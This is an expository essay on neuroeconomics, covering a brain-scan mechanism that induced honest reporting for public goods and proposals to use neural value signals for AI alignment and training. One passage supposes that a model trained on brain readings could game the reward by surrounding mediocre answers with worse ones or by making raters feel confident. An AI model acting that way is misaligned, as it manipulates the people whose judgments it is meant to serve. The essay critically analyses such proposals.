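A brain reading can be useful even if nobody can determine what a person really prefers. Krajbich (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, describes an experiment in which he, Colin Camerer, John Ledyard and Antonio Rangel used brain scans to get people to report honestly how much they would gain from a shared project. The researchers set those gains themselves, so there was no question about what anyone really preferred.

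### Paying for a public good

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including people who don't pay for it. Suppose five households in a building are considering hiring a security guard, and each household's share of the bill depends on how much it says it wants one. Each household then has a reason to say it hardly cares. If they all do, the building goes without a guard that most of them want. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

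An ideal payment rule would have four properties. The group would buy the good exactly when it was worth more than it cost, honesty would be each person's best strategy whatever the others did, the payments would cover the cost, and nobody would expect to lose by taking part. Krajbich cites a 1977 proof by Green and Laffont that no rule relying only on what people report can have all four.

The Caltech team therefore added a second source of information. Ten people each played 50 rounds in a scanner. In each round, a screen showed the participant how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). The good cost $5 for every member of the group. Participants then reported whether their value was low or high, and a classifier predicted from their brain activity which of the two it was. The group bought the good if the reports, counted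 as $1 or $9 each, added up to more than the cost.

If the group bought the good, participants received its value in cash and made a payment that depended on both the report and the scan. Krajbich (2011) explains the full rule in his doctoral thesis:

| | Classifier guesses high | Classifier guesses low |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Participant reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

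Suppose the classifier is right 60 per cent of the time and Anna's value is high. If she is honest, she should expect to pay

0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7.

If she reports a low value, she should expect to pay

0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10.

The lie costs her $3 on average. Ben, whose value is low, expects to pay nothing if he is honest and $10 if he lies. The group then shares any surplus or shortfall equally, so a liar in a group of five gets back a fifth of what the lie cost, but honesty is still the better strategy.

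People with high values reported them truthfully 99.5 per cent of the time, and people with low values 96.5 per cent. The groups achieved 93 per cent of the net benefit they could have had if everyone's value had been public knowledge. The researchers calculated that without a scan, a rule that kept the other three properties could achieve at most 23 per cent. Groups using such a rule would have to turn down many worthwhile projects. For example, when three of a group's five members have high values, the good is worth $29 to the group and costs $25, but the group would buy it less than one time in five.

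The 23 per cent figure is theoretical, so it doesn't show how the same people would have behaved without a scanner. Krajbich notes that free-riding also falls in laboratory experiments when people can talk beforehand or punish those who don't contribute.

### Why a weak signal was enough

The researchers told participants that the classifier was right 60 per cent of the time, based on an earlier experiment with 14 people. In the main experiment it was right 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which by itself isn't reliably better than guessing. The lower accuracy made little difference to the participants because they got no feedback during the experiment. When the researchers asked them afterwards how accurate the classifier would be, their average guess was 64 per cent.

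The researchers had also shown participants, with calculations, that honesty would earn them the most. The high rate of truthful reporting is therefore good evidence that people respond to an incentive they understand and believe in, but much weaker evidence that the scanner could measure their values.

If participants had learned the classifier's real accuracy from experience, those with high values would have had almost no incentive to be honest. At 56 per cent accuracy, Anna should expect to pay $7.60 if she is honest and $8.00 if she lies. Below about 55 per cent, lying would cost her less. A designer could restore the incentive with larger penalties, and Krajbich proves in his thesis that any informative signal of value is enough in principle.

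Larger penalties make taking part riskier, though. Even at 60 per cent accuracy, an honest Ben has a 40 per cent chance of paying $30 for a good worth about $1 to him. Suppose he minds losing a dollar twice as much as he likes gaining one. Leaving aside the good itself and the group's adjustment, the payments then feel to him like an average loss of

0.4 × 2 × $30 − 0.6 × $20 = $12,

so he would rather stay out. The thesis confirms that strong loss aversion can make people unwilling to take part, and shows that a different set of payments or a more accurate classifier would help.

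The group used people's reports to decide whether to buy the good, and the scans only made lying expensive. A group of five that relied solely on the classifier's predictions, which were 60 per cent accurate, would have made the right decision about 57 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

This use of brain data doesn't depend on any of the five claims in the common-currency hypothesis. All the rewards were money, so the signal didn't have to cover different kinds of reward. The classifier used the 100 voxels that best separated high values from low ones, wherever in the brain they were. It might have detected excitement at seeing a large number, which would have worked just as well. Krajbich suggests that pupil size or facial muscle activity might also work.

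### From assigned values to real ones

The researchers could train their classifier because they knew the right answer for every round, but nobody knows what a security guard is worth to Anna. To avoid relying on her word, a researcher would have to train the classifier on things she has no reason to lie about, such as snacks, and then apply it to the guard. That requires the brain to use a shared code for the value of both, and a common scale as well if the result is to be an amount of money. Classifiers have transferred between snacks, goods and money with modest accuracy, but a guard for the whole building is unlike any of these.

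Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, give a reason to doubt that neural value can measure preference. They used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something they can't buy in a shop, such as cleaner air. The values people stated for environmental proposals did not correlate with brain activity, either within individuals or across the group. In some participants, however, they correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control and changes of decision strategy.

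People may have no settled value for an environmental proposal until someone asks, or they may state what they think they ought to pay. The signal may also have been too weak to detect. In any of these cases, a classifier trained on brain responses to snacks would have trouble with public goods, where free-riding matters most.

Rangel has suggested a more ambitious use. In a Caltech announcement, he imagines finding out whether a new highway is worth the money by scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from it, instead of holding a vote. A rough signal might be enough if officials used the scans only to check what people reported. But if the scans replaced the reports, officials would need to add up different people's readings, and no brain measurement shows that equal readings mean equal benefits.

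### Looking for human values in the brain

Some writers on AI safety have hoped that neuroeconomics could help specify what an AI system should aim for. Luke Muehlhauser's forum post *The Neuroscience of Desire* (2011) says more than a dozen studies show that the vmPFC and the striatum encode the subjective utility of different goods on a common scale. It says later posts will discuss what such research means for Friendly AI, a term for advanced AI that benefits people.

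The post stated the hypothesis more confidently than the evidence allowed. Its evidence for a common scale includes recordings from monkeys choosing between juices, but it omits the 2009 experiment by Chib and colleagues, which used several categories of goods. The post also says that valuation areas keep absolute values and only the later choice areas rescale them. This claim would have mattered most to an outside observer, but range adaptation in the value cells of the OFC has since made it look doubtful.

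A year later, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) made a more specific proposal in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. People's choices are often inconsistent, so it is hard to infer a single utility function from them. An earlier method by Nielsen and Jensen treated the inconsistencies as random slips. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that many of them come from habit interfering with a deliberative, goal-directed system. The deliberative system might contain a consistent utility function that researchers could extract directly.

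A diner might usually order crème caramel and occasionally order fruit. Suppose her deliberative system gives the fruit a value of 6 and the crème caramel a value of 4, but habit adds 5 to the crème caramel, bringing it to 9. A researcher who treats her inconsistent choices as random errors would take her fruit orders to be the mistakes. If the researcher could identify the 5 points that come from habit and subtract them, the fruit would have the higher value.

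The second method works only if researchers can measure the deliberative system separately. A reading of 9 from the vmPFC at the moment of choice doesn't show how much of it is due to habit. A devaluation test, such as telling the diner that tonight's crème caramel has gone sour, might show where to look for the deliberative signal. But researchers could extract a utility function from that signal only if it also had a common scale and remained stable from one dinner to the next.

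Muehlhauser and Helm themselves report evidence that neural value is not stable. The brain seems to encode value relative to a reference point that shifts with attention and with whether people feel they own something. They also assume that people would, on reflection, side with their deliberative system. That may be right for dessert, but it is less clear for affection or loyalty, which may owe a good deal to habit and automatic feeling. Few people would want an AI to remove these as errors.

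They intend the values extracted from brain data to be only a starting point. Following a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, they would have an AI use them to work out what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they wish they had.

In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) use neuroscience differently, to describe the human motives an AI could start with. They begin with emotional systems that humans may share with other mammals, including fear, rage, play, care, and panic or grief. They then add specifically human forms of these motives, such as gift giving and family membership, and finally the products of deliberation and several thousand years of culture. An AI that started with this picture could learn a particular person's values from fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while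 learning.

This proposal doesn't read anyone's value signal, so it doesn't depend on any of the five claims, but it also provides no exchange rates. An AI might know in advance that parents care for their children and fear pain, but it would still have to find out how much pain a particular parent would accept for a child's sake. Sarma and colleagues also regard unreliable findings in biology and psychology as a key obstacle, and have started a project to choose studies for replication. That seems a sensible place to begin, given how much the 70 teams disagreed about one set of scans.

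### Training AI systems on brain data

A newer proposal would use neural value signals to train AI systems. Developers commonly tune language models with human feedback, by having people rate a model's answers and training the model to give more of the kind they rate highly. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues that ratings capture only part of how people evaluate things. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, proposes adding brain data, in a method called reinforcement learning from human brain.

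The argument starts from the premise that all voluntary actions originate in brain activity. A scan records that activity imperfectly, but it may pick up something that never shows up in what a person says or does. To measure values, Donoso suggests using fMRI to record activity in the ventral striatum, vmPFC, OFC, amygdala and insula at the same time. Researchers could then try to correct for novelty, salience and effort, which also affect these areas.

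Donoso supports a common currency by citing the experiment by Chib and colleagues, which is strong evidence of overlap but not of a common scale. Whether overlap is enough depends on how developers would use the signal. Suppose Anna reads two answers to the same question in a scanner, and developers train a model to favor the one with the higher reading. This requires only that her signal rises with the quality of such answers and that she is looking for the better one. If developers combine her readings for recipes with her readings for legal advice, they need a common scale. If they combine readings from different days, the signal must also be stable over time, and if they add Ben's readings, they need a way to compare his with hers.

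Range adaptation would be a particular problem in training an AI system, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises the reward. A system rewarded for high neural readings could learn to surround a mediocre answer with worse ones. It could also learn to give answers that make the person being measured feel confident, since confidence seems to raise the signal too.

Donoso also suggests that brain data might be more objective than ratings because some valuation is automatic. But an automatic signal can still depend on the task, as it did in the recordings from patients who were judging age.

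Several research groups have trained artificial agents on brain signals, though not on the kind of value signal that the hypothesis describes. Donoso cites robotics experiments from 2010 onwards that decoded responses to rewards and errors from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In 2025, Aquino and colleagues used signals from electrodes implanted in the cingulate cortex to guide a model in a decision-making task. Donoso found little research that used higher-level valuation to train agents.

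Error signals can be useful to a robot. Suppose Anna watches a robot arm that is supposed to pick up a cup, and a decoder recognises from her EEG, with 70 per cent accuracy, whether she has seen a mistake. If the robot repeats a movement three times and uses the majority result, that result is right about 78 per cent of the time, provided the decoder's errors are independent. The robot can learn to pick up the cup this way, but it can't learn whether Anna would rather have had tea or a biscuit, because her reaction to a mistake depends on the goal she already has. This kind of learning doesn't depend on any of the five claims, so its success isn't evidence for a common currency.

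EEG is portable and inexpensive, but it mainly records the cortex and locates activity imprecisely. It is therefore unlikely to give a clear reading from the ventral striatum, one of the regions proposed to encode value on a common scale. fMRI covers the whole brain, but the machines are expensive and the person being scanned has to lie still. Donoso hopes that software will eventually predict fMRI activity from EEG. Such software could fill in what is generally true of human brains, but it couldn't recover facts about a person's preferences that had left no trace in their EEG.

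### A scan or a question

Krajbich's experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a scan can add to what people report. Each participant spent about 28 minutes in the scanner, and the classifier made 50 guesses between high and low. Information theory measures such guesses in bits, where one bit is the information in a completely reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A guess that is right with probability p provides

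1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

| Source | Bits per answer | Bits from 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier at 56 per cent accuracy | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Classifier at 60 per cent accuracy | 0.029 | 1.5 |
| Participants' own reports | 0.87 | 43 |

At the accuracy it achieved, the classifier extracted less information from the entire scan than one honest yes-or-no answer provides. Participants took at most three seconds to give each report. The comparison slightly favors the reports, because the scanner helped keep participants honest, and it may understate what later classifiers could extract from the same brain activity.

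Repeating the measurement improves accuracy, but slowly. A researcher using a classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time would need about 65 readings to reach 95 per cent confidence about a single item. At the pace of this experiment, Anna would have to spend more than half an hour in the scanner for the researcher to learn whether her value for one item was high or low. This assumes that errors are independent between readings, and some probably aren't. If Anna finds an item exciting but doesn't want it, the classifier may make the same mistake every time.

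People training an assistant for their own use have little reason to lie to it, so it can ask them what they prefer. A scan is more useful when people benefit from lying, as with the public good, or when they can't speak or press a button. Muehlhauser and Helm point to another situation, in which people don't know their own preferences. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, men looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

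That is a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but not yet a reason to use a scanner, because a researcher who wanted to know which face a man had preferred would do better to look at his original choice. If he had chosen differently a minute later, a classifier trained on his choices could not independently determine which choice was the mistake.
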